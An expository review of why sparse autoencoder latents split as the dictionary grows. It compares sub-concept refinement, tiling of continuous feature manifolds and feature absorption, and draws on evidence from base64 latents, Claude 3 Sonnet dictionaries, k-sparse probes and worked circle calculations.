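# Why sparse autoencoder latents split as the dictionary grows: continuous features, sub-concepts and absorption

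## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it means for a latent to split

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts a person can interpret. It holds a dictionary of directions and describes each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few of them. When researchers train a second autoencoder with a larger dictionary on the same network, one broad unit in the small dictionary often has several narrower counterparts in the large one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) named this feature splitting. In one of its examples, a single unit for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) split into three. Researchers still disagree about why splitting happens, which matters because people tend to read the dictionary as an inventory of what the network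 represents.

### Activations, features and latents

When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number (768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model). Individual numbers rarely have a single clear meaning. In a small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

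The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is something the network itself represents, such as the fact that a text is in French. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network has more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited harm as long as few features are present at once.

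This picture relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of directions, each direction encodes one concept, and the distance along it gives the concept's strength. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the hypothesis covers only part of what networks do. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the activations for temperatures, ages and colours lie along smooth, often curved shapes. A feature whose values lie on such a curve or surface is called a feature manifold, and no single direction describes it.

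A latent is one unit of the autoencoder. Its encoder determines when it fires, and it then adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction. Much of the literature, including the 2023 paper that named feature splitting, uses "feature" for both the latent and the thing the network represents. This hides the problem that a given latent may not correspond to anything the network represents.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

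Write $x$ for the activation vector. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, latent $i$ fires with strength

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $w_i$ holds the latent's encoder weights, $c_i$ shifts its threshold, and $b$ is a bias that all latents share. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

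$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, with length one. Nothing forces $w_i$ and $d_i$ to point the same way, so a latent can respond to one direction and write another, which is what makes absorption possible. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the loss

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of which use many latents.

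The sum in the penalty is the L1 of the latents' activations. Their L0 is the number of latents that fire. If two latents fire at strengths 3 and 4 and the rest stay at zero, L1 is 7 and L0 is 2. Researchers want a low L0, but a count changes in whole steps and provides no gradient for training, so they penalize L1 instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the side effects. The L1 penalty pushes activations below their proper size, and if the length of $d_i$ were not fixed, the autoencoder could lower L1 without changing its reconstruction by lengthening its decoder directions and shrinking its activations to match. TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest activations on each input and setting the others to zero, which caps L0 at $k$.

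Dictionary width is the number of latents. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Over that 128-fold increase, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average L0 rose only from about 35 to 44. The average latent therefore fired on roughly one token in 22 in the narrowest dictionary and one in 2,200 in the widest. Some narrowing would occur whatever the network represents, because latents must on average become rarer if L0 hardly changes while the dictionary grows.

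### Matching latents across widths

Researchers train the smaller and larger autoencoders separately and then decide which latents of the larger one succeed which latents of the smaller one, so a latent that "splits" does not literally divide. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that dictionaries trained this way need not be nested. Every report of a split therefore depends on the rule used to match latents, and researchers use several different rules.

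The rule that needs the least computation compares decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, matched each latent of a larger dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one. This rule gives every latent an ancestor, and some of the resulting pairs had little in common in what they meant or when they fired. Leask and colleagues added a threshold, counting a latent as a version of one in the smaller dictionary only if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, and otherwise as new. They lowered the threshold to 0.4 for dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They chose both values through exploratory analysis, with some support from the finding that adding latents below the threshold tended to improve the smaller dictionary's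 reconstruction.

The choice of threshold affects which latents count as new. A latent halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely qualifies as a successor of both at a threshold of 0.7. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it is new under the GPT-2 threshold but a successor of all three under the Gemma threshold.

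The alternative is to compare which inputs two latents fire on and how strongly. Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine between two latents' activations using only the tokens on which one of them fired, repeated this for the other, and kept the higher score. They linked pairs that scored above about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph readable while still showing some of its richness. Latents merged as well as split as the dictionary grew, so the graph was messier than a tree.

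Restricting the tokens in this way greatly changes the similarity score. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised split where several pieces share the old latent's direction, never fire at the same time, and together reproduce its activations exactly. Without the restriction, the activation similarity between the old latent and a piece equals the square root of that piece's share of the old latent's energy (its mean squared activation). Four equal pieces score 0.5 each and twenty-five equal pieces score 0.2 each, even though both splits are perfect. With the restriction, every piece scores 1, because its activations match the old latent's on every token where the piece fires. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses a stricter rule, pairing latents from two differently built dictionaries only if their activations correlate at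 0.7 or more and their decoder cosine is above 0.7. Applied to a clean split, that rule would discard nearly every piece with less than about half the old latent's energy.

Decoder and activation similarity can also contradict each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse. The first can happen when two latents write the same direction on different inputs, and the second when two features that always occur together at equal strength have perpendicular directions. The two measures seem to agree better in trained dictionaries. For the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found a coefficient of determination of 0.87 between them, among pairs whose decoder cosine was above 0.5. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched latents once by decoder weights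 and once by encoder weights, and a minority got a different partner each time.

That last comparison used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. It cannot show a split, because each latent gets at most one partner. Suvorikova and colleagues instead let a latent's energy spread over many counterparts in whatever fractions fit best. In two dictionaries trained on a tiny story-writing model, 98.75 percent of the energy of one latent for words like "mom" and "dad" went to a single counterpart, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the counterpart's energy, so whether the two count as the same latent depends on which one you start from.

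A latent can also lack a match when the two dictionaries have the same width. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which two GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width differed only in their random starting point. About 6 percent of the latents in one had no match in the other at the 0.7 threshold.

### Four things that can happen to a broad latent

In refinement, the narrower latents correspond to distinct sub-concepts that the network represents. For example, a latent for musical instruments splits into latents for violins, drums and pianos, and the network has a separate feature for each.

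In tiling, the network has one continuous feature, and each latent covers a limited region of it. For example, latents for freezing, mild and hot weather might divide up a temperature scale that has no natural boundaries.

A composite latent represents a frequent combination of simpler features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates one latent instead of two.

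In feature absorption, the broad parent latent remains, but it fails to fire on some of its cases because a narrower child latent now supplies the parent's direction there. For example, a latent for dogs doesn't fire on poodles because the poodle latent already adds the "dog" direction along with its own. Shi and colleagues review a similar case, in which a latent for words that start with S doesn't fire on "short".

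Zhang and colleagues put splitting and absorption into the language of sets. Let $\theta$ be the set of inputs on which a latent of the small dictionary fires, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ the corresponding sets for narrower latents in the large one. Splitting means that

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

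In words, the pieces jointly cover the old latent's territory and barely overlap. They link the lack of overlap to sparsity, since overlapping pieces would fire together and raise the number of active latents. For absorption, let $C_{\text{child}}$ be a concept contained in a broader concept $C_{\text{parent}}$, and let $\theta_{\text{parent}}$ be the set on which the parent's latent fires. Absorption occurs when

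$$\mu\big(C_{\text{child}} \setminus \theta_{\text{parent}}\big) > 0$$

where $\mu$ measures the share of the data. Some inputs that belong to the child concept, and so to the parent concept too, fail to activate the parent's latent.

Splitting is defined only by which inputs each latent fires on, whereas absorption also depends on concepts that a person has specified. Suppose a latent in a small dictionary fires on all 1,000 dog texts in a sample, 50 of which are about poodles. In a larger dictionary, one latent fires on the 50 poodle texts and another on the remaining 950. This meets the definition of splitting, because the two sets are disjoint and together make up the original 1,000. It is also absorption if the latent that fires on 950 texts is supposed to mean "dog", but someone who labelled that latent "dogs other than poodles" would see nothing wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues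 accordingly describe absorption as a mismatch between a latent's intended label and its actual coverage.

### One observation, several causes

The other cases also fit the splitting formula. Violins, drums and pianos divide up the instruments, and cold, mild and hot divide up the temperatures. In the colour-and-shape example, blue squares, circles and triangles divide up the blue shapes, even though no finer kind of blue exists there. For any particular split, we still have to determine whether the network has distinct sub-concepts, one continuous feature, or simpler features that the dictionary has combined, and whether a parent latent that appears to have narrowed has in fact lost cases to a child.

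The training objective does little to show whether a latent split because of real sub-concepts or because of a bend in a continuous feature. If several latents replace one, never fire together, and fire as strongly on their inputs as the old one did, L1 and L0 stay the same. The total loss then falls if the new directions fit their own inputs even slightly better than the shared direction did. Both real sub-concepts and a bend in a continuous feature would produce that better fit.

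The gain may not require structure of that sort. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight up to about 7.

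## The view that larger dictionaries uncover real sub-concepts

Bricken and colleagues, who named feature splitting, conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return some idealised set of "true features". They suggested that these features often come in clusters of similar ones, which the network packs into nearly the same direction. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it covers roughly the same features with broader latents. On this view, latents split because a wider dictionary has room to describe the members of a cluster separately.

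The conjecture must still explain why features cluster, because features that point in similar directions interfere with each other, and earlier theory had expected them to spread out. Bricken and colleagues suggest that similar features have similar effects on the network's output. For example, a network might have several features for full stops in different kinds of text. All of them should make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next, so they produce similar activations.

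If the conjecture is right, the choice of width matters less than it seems to, since a small dictionary gives a usable summary of what a larger one describes in detail. It would also explain why Bricken and colleagues found latents in small dictionaries that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Such a feature had no obvious use in the layer they studied, because the network could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which. In larger dictionaries they found many "P" latents, which fired in different contexts and had different effects on the output. They concluded that the single "P" latent summarized these.

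Leask and colleagues cite the same phenomenon as a challenge to the idea that autoencoders find a canonical set of units. Splitting by itself is consistent with both views, and it supports the conjecture only if the narrow latents are better candidates than the broad one for what the network represents.

### Base64 in a one-layer model

The original evidence comes from a very small language model, with one attention block followed by one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries on those neurons' activations, keeping the penalty weight fixed and increasing the width. The three narrowest had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. When they plotted the decoder directions of all three on one map, latents for base64 formed one tight cluster and latents for Arabic script formed another.

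As the dictionary grew, the number of base64 latents went from one to three to many more. The single latent in the smallest dictionary seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string, and the three in the next dictionary together seemed to cover the same tokens. Two of the three were easy to identify because one fired mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits.

The third latent had no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, so Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings in each latent's top examples. Only the third latent's examples contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text. Nobody had been looking for a distinction between base64 that encodes text and base64 that encodes something else, so the finding is hard to dismiss as a researcher's preconception. But top examples only show what a latent does when it fires most strongly,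 and Bricken and colleagues warn that a unit with several meanings can seem to have just one if you look only at those examples.

A second network, trained on the same text from a different random starting point, had a latent whose activity correlated with the letter latent's at 0.85. Across the 4,096-latent dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. The letter latent is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still result from a bias in the method, which would affect both networks.

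Evidence for the narrow latents also does not count against a broad feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), which uses the base64 split as an example, argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, the network could have a general base64 feature even though the larger dictionary has no latent for it.

### The pieces predict different next tokens

The best argument that the sub-concepts are real is based on how the latents affect the network's output. A standard sparse autoencoder trains only on activations and gets no information about how the network uses them afterwards. If the latents from a split have different effects on the output, and those effects make sense, that is evidence for real sub-concepts that is independent of the training objective.

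A one-layer model makes these effects easy to calculate, because the path from the neurons to the output is almost linear. When latent $i$ fires with strength $f_i(x)$, it changes the scores of all possible next tokens by approximately

$$f_i(x)\, U d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and the matrix $U$ combines all the steps between the neurons and the scores. The entries of $U d_i$ are the latent's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. A large positive entry means that the latent makes that token more likely.

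Two latents with the same decoder direction have the same logit weights. In the idealised split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the new latents keep the old latent's direction and divide its inputs among themselves, so they would all predict the same tokens. If the new latents predict different tokens, the larger dictionary has done more than divide the inputs of one direction.

The letter and digit latents for base64 predict largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower weights to digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so it would cut "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". After a single-digit token, the next token therefore can't start with a digit. Treating digits separately improves the network's predictions even in a random string. Ten of the 64 characters in base64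 are digits, so a network that didn't do this would put something like 16 percent of its probability on continuations that never occur.

The word "the" gives a similar result. The 512-latent dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, and its top predictions are general mathematical words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning predicts "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology predicts "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory predicts "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". An even larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", though each of these might also be a combination of a "the" feature and a topic feature.

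Bricken and colleagues tested whether the narrow latents reflect only patterns in the text by shuffling the network's weights and training a dictionary on the result. Many of the latents responded to single tokens. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. Training had evidently given the original network structure that the text alone doesn't supply. Together with the logit weights, this is good evidence that the network treats the cases differently, but weaker evidence that each case has its own feature.

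### From San Francisco to eleven latents

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the network. They then looked for latents with similar decoder directions and found that one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary had two counterparts in the next and eleven in the largest.

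Some latents in the larger dictionaries had no predecessor. The two larger dictionaries contained a group of earthquake latents, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* also reports that larger dictionaries learn both latents similar to those in smaller dictionaries and entirely new ones. Widening a dictionary therefore adds concepts that the smaller one missed, as well as splitting those it had.

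Templeton and colleagues also measured which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods got their own latents. The main factor was how often the concept's name appeared in the training text. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still fire). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have that chance, compared with roughly once in a million in the smallest dictionary.

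The conjecture predicts something like this, since a larger dictionary would capture rarer features that the network already had. Sonnet could list every London borough, for example, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them. But the same result means that the dictionary size at which a narrow latent appears depends heavily on how common the concept is in the text. If one concept splits at 4 million latents and another at 34 million, we can't infer that the network distinguishes the first more sharply.

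The check on next-token predictions is also harder to apply here, because many later layers process the activations before the network produces an output. Templeton and colleagues instead set latents to unusual values and observed the model's behaviour. When they set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that one narrow latent has a specific effect. To show that the eleven San Francisco latents are distinct sub-concepts, we would need to repeat the test on each one and find that their effects differ in ways that match their labels.

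### Counting splits with k-sparse probes

The examples so far depend on someone noticing a family of related latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses a test that detects splits automatically, as long as the researcher can label the concept in advance. The paper applies this test to the first letter of a word, which is easy to label, in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations or, in this case, on an autoencoder's latents. A k-sparse probe may use only $k$ latents. Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They then keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights and train a new probe on those alone, for every $k$ from 1 to 15. A second latent improves the classifier noticeably if the concept has split, but adds little if one latent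 captures the whole concept.

They measure the improvement with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". A probe for "starts with L" had a noticeably higher F1 score when it could use both latents. The score for "N" hardly changed with a second latent. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after inspecting cases like "L", where F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses it, and also requires a latent to reach an F1 above 0.4 to count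 as representing a letter.

If the latents never fire on the wrong letter, precision is 1 and F1 depends only on recall. The threshold then catches a split only if the second latent covers at least about 6 percent of the cases. For example, if the lowercase latent covers 90 percent and the uppercase latent covers the rest, adding the uppercase latent raises F1 from 0.947 to 1, and this increase of 0.053 counts as a split. If the lowercase latent covers 95 percent, the increase is only 0.026 and the test misses the split.

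The test can also miss very fine splits. If 70 latents each covered an equal share of a concept, the best single latent would have an F1 of 0.028 and the best pair 0.056. This difference is below the threshold, so the test would not detect the split. The test works best when a concept has split into a few large pieces.

The test examines one dictionary at a time, so it avoids the problem of matching latents across widths. But it can't identify the cause of a split. Latents for cold and hot weather would pass it with the label "mentions temperature", whether the network represents temperature as two features or as one continuous scale. The "L" result is also open to interpretation, since the network might represent the letter and its case separately.

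Chanin and colleagues also found more splits per letter in sparser (lower-L0) dictionaries. Because the network was the same throughout, the number of pieces must depend partly on how the researcher trains the dictionary, so it can't be a direct count of the network's sub-concepts. Researchers also disagree about whether such splits are a defect. Chanin and colleagues don't think they are necessarily a problem, because the pieces are easy to identify. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, penalizes even interpretable splits, on the grounds that a dictionary should be able to keep its general concepts.

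### Other ways to get the same evidence

In the graph that Bricken and colleagues drew, latents merged as well as split. The graph was therefore not the tree suggested by the simplest version of the conjecture, in which each narrow latent comes from one broad latent.

The lack of a tree rules out nesting, but the conjecture doesn't require nesting. Suppose there are six true features in a row, numbered 1 to 6, where neighbours are similar. A dictionary with two latents might group them as 1–3 and 4–6, and a dictionary with three as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The middle latent of the larger dictionary covers one feature from each latent of the smaller one, so it looks like a merger even though all six features are real and separate. The lack of a tree doesn't support the conjecture either, because a continuous feature split between two latents and then three would produce the same graph.

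A more serious problem is that some splits don't correspond to any recognisable sub-concept. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied a task in which a language model has to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. One relevant attribute is the order of the two names, which has only two possible values. The dictionaries consistently split it into ten or more latents, each firing on a small set of examples with no clear common meaning, even though those latents could have represented other attributes. The latents were more similar across random starting points and datasets than expected by chance, so overfitting can't fully explain them. Recurrence across training runs, as with the base64 letter latent, therefore isn't enough to show that a narrow latent represents a real sub-concept.

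Dictionaries can also give many latents to a direction in the activations that barely affects the network's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared ordinary dictionaries with ones trained to preserve the network's output. The decoder directions overlapped less in the dictionaries trained on output, which the paper interprets as less splitting. Shi and colleagues describe a case from this work in which an ordinary dictionary had 593 latents clustered around one direction along which the activations varied a great deal, while a dictionary trained partly on the output had two. Replacing the value along that direction with values from other inputs hardly changed the network's predictions, except at the first token. This makes it hard to see the 593 latents as sub-concepts that the network uses.

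*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) approaches the question from the network's weights. Its method breaks the weights of a small four-layer model into simple parts, so that only a few are needed for any given input. The output must be preserved when any combination of the other parts is removed, even if some of them stay switched on. This penalises needless splits, because if the method cut one mechanism into many narrow, similar pieces, the pieces not needed for an input could still add to the output and distort it.

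For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They counted a latent as split if more than one latent in a larger dictionary matched it with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5. By this measure, 57.0 percent of the latents in a transcoder with about 4,000 latents had split in one with about 32,000. With the weight-based method, an eightfold increase in capacity split only 2.7 percent of the parts.

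That gap suggests much of the splitting comes from the way dictionaries are trained. But one part of the weights could handle all base64 tokens and still treat digits differently from letters, in which case the letter and digit latents would describe a real difference in the activations. The decomposition is also imperfect. Shi and colleagues point out that a determined search can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal drastically changes the output.

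The remaining argument, from next-token predictions, rules out arbitrary divisions of a single direction but not a continuous feature. Suppose a network represents temperature along a quarter of a circle, from cold at an angle of 0 degrees to hot at 90, and three latents cover it with decoder directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Suppose the score for "snow" depends on the activation's component in the cold direction, and the score for "sunburn" on its component in the hot direction. At equal strength, the three latents add 1, 0.71 and 0 to the score for "snow", and 0, 0.71 and 1 to the score for "sunburn". Their predictions differ just as Bricken and colleagues observed, even though the network has a single feature.

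This view is more plausible for some latents than for others. A token either is a single digit or isn't, so the digit latent probably marks a real boundary. Academic subjects blend into one another, and a text can fall anywhere between machine learning, statistics and pure mathematics, so the latents for "the" could easily each cover part of a continuous range of topics.

Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They note that a feature may have more than one dimension, and that for some feature manifolds no single list of directions would be the right description. They add in parentheses that this may be why latents kept splitting. They don't treat it as a strict alternative to their conjecture, since a group of correlated features can form a kind of manifold. About eight months later, Templeton and colleagues still called feature manifolds "quite plausible".

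## The view that narrow latents tile a continuous feature

The suggestion that feature manifolds might explain splitting built on a sketch from a few months earlier in Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (May 2023). Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked how a network should represent something that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve in an image. The possible orientations form a circle, so a network could represent them with two neurons, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Google's image-recognition network InceptionV1 instead has about ten neurons that each respond to a limited range of orientations.

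Olah and Batson built a toy version with many features spaced evenly around a circle. For each data point they drew a random angle $\theta$ and a strength $m$. The feature at angle $\varphi$ then had the value

$$x_\varphi = m\cos\left(\frac{\varphi-\theta}{\ell}\right) \ \text{ if } \ \frac{|\varphi-\theta|}{\ell}\le\frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad x_\varphi = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how far a feature can be from $\theta$ and still be active. They varied $\ell$ and looked at how a small network embedded the features. They called the outcome "emergent discretization", meaning that separate units appeared even though the data were continuous. They also called the results extremely preliminary, and had hints that the pattern at the smallest length scale was only a failure of training.

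In this toy model, the network itself divides the circle. If language models do the same, the pieces are real units, and a dictionary that finds them is an example of refinement. Tiling can explain splitting only if the network's own representation stays continuous and the dictionary divides it.

### From a circle to a sum of manifolds

Olah made the idea more precise in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He proposed that as a feature becomes more intense, the activation should move outward along a ray from a fixed point. An ordinary feature is a single ray, while a feature manifold is a continuous family of rays, where the angle gives the meaning and the distance from the fixed point gives the intensity. None of these rays is privileged, so counting each one as a feature would give infinitely many features. This offers a simple explanation for splitting, since a small dictionary can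 cover only a few of the rays and a larger one can cover more.

Any such family could also be a set of separate features that happen to occur together. Olah suggests continuity as evidence for a manifold, meaning that an in-between value, such as midnight on Tuesday, should have an in-between representation.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were missing from the known family of neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the curve detectors all read from one continuous manifold. If so, there is no correct number of curve detectors, and finding more of them does not mean that the network has more orientation features than previously counted. The method in *Structuring Sparsity* looks for groups of directions, so it had to return something with several dimensions,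 but it did not force position within a group to follow the curve's orientation smoothly. The continuous account also explains why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, since *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) found a component of the manifold that responds in the same way.

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues turned the idea into a general model of activations, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds. With $M$ manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_M$, an activation is

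$$x = \sum_{i \in S} g_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \qquad |S| \ll M$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on this input, $m_i$ is the position on manifold $i$, and $g_i$ maps that position to a point in activation space. For a sentence about a 40-year-old on a cold day, the network would add a point from its age curve to a point from its temperature curve. If every manifold is a single ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

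A manifold's intrinsic dimension can be smaller than the dimension of the space needed to contain it. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, because a single angle gives the position on it, but it only fits in a plane, which has two. A dictionary works with straight directions, so the dimension of the containing space determines how many it needs.

Bhalla and colleagues present the model as a scenario they can analyse exactly, without claiming that networks satisfy it. They describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. Fel and colleagues also treat the model as a hypothesis.

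### Why extra latents pay off on a circle

The circle is simple enough to calculate by hand. Take a circle of radius one centred on the dictionary's bias point, and place $n$ decoder directions at equal spacing around it. Every point on the circle then lies on a decoder direction or between two neighbouring ones, and those two latents can reconstruct it exactly. If $\psi$ is the angle between the point and the midpoint of the gap, the two activations add up to

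$$\frac{\cos\psi}{\cos(\pi/n)}$$

At the edge of the gap, the point lies exactly on one latent's direction and the sum is 1. In the middle the two latents partly pull against each other and the sum is highest. With four latents, it reaches 1.41. The average over the whole circle is

$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\frac{\cos\psi}{\cos(\pi/n)}\,d\psi = \frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

The table gives this average for three dictionary sizes. The last column covers the case where only the nearest latent may fire, and it fires at the best possible strength.

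| Latents on the circle | Mean L1 with exact reconstruction | Share of the circle on which each latent fires | Mean squared error with only the nearest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 1/2 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 1/4 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1/12 | 0.006 |

Each added latent lowers the L1 penalty by a smaller amount, though the reduction never quite reaches zero. A fifth latent reduces the penalty by 0.117, a ninth by 0.012 and a twenty-fifth by less than 0.001. Training an autoencoder with an L1 penalty therefore favors replacing broad latents with narrower ones, even though the circle has no parts for them to correspond to.

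A penalty on L0, by contrast, gives no reason to go beyond the three latents needed to surround the centre, as long as reconstruction is exact. This is because two latents fire at almost every point, however many the dictionary has. But a TopK autoencoder may not be able to use two active latents for every circle. If it can use only one, adding latents to the dictionary reduces the error, as the last column shows. Both kinds of autoencoder can therefore tile the circle.

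The calculation assumes an ideal encoder that always finds the combination of latents that reconstructs the input exactly with the lowest L1. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* makes the same assumption in its theory of splitting. A real ReLU encoder can match this ideal with four latents, because each activation is then the positive part of one coordinate. With eight latents, the ideal activation has a sharp corner at the latent's own direction. A ReLU encoder produces a rounded bump there, which leads to some reconstruction error or a higher L1.

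Training can find a tiling, at least for points on a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on such points and show the solutions for 4, 8 and 24 latents. The latents spread out around the circle, each firing on its own arc, and the total loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew.

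It did not find them when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and in that case the loss soon stopped falling. An ideal encoder would reduce the loss by the same proportion at every distance, so the encoder is a likely cause. A latent needs a threshold to fire on a narrow arc, and a threshold that suits points at one distance is wrong for points at another.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

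A dictionary doesn't have to tile a manifold. It can also use a few latents as coordinate axes and describe every point with the same ones. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Suppose a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ fits inside a flat subspace of $q$ dimensions. The dictionary captures it at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed group $G$ of at most $q$ latents such that

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on } \mathcal{M}$$

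In this formula, $x$ is measured from the bias point. "Fixed" means that the group must be the same across the whole manifold.

Shattering and dilution differ in how much the sets of latents that fire at different places on the manifold overlap. In shattering, the sets are nearly disjoint, so the latents divide the manifold between them, and one latent takes over from another along it. The number of latents then grows with the size of the manifold. In dilution, the sets overlap substantially, but no group of $q$ or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold. Several latents encode each region in parallel, and the total number of latents is often about ten times the dimension of the subspace. Bhalla and colleagues count both as forms of tiling and also use Ising couplings, which measure which latents tend to fire together, to distinguish them.

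The difference affects how split latents can be interpreted. If a temperature scale were shattered, each latent would mean something like "between 10 and 15 degrees", and a researcher could read the scale off the labels. If it were diluted instead, the latents' ranges would overlap irregularly, and a researcher relying on the labels would infer more distinctions than the dictionary makes.

Their subspace recovery theorem states conditions under which capture is guaranteed:

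- The manifold lies in a flat subspace of $q$ dimensions.
- The dictionary contains $q$ latents whose decoder directions span exactly that subspace.
- The cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, is at most $\mu$, where $\mu < 1/(2q-1)$.
- The autoencoder reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most $\delta$.

An idealised sparse encoder using this dictionary then captures the manifold at a precision proportional to $\delta$. The proof uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the best-fitting direction and subtracts its contribution.

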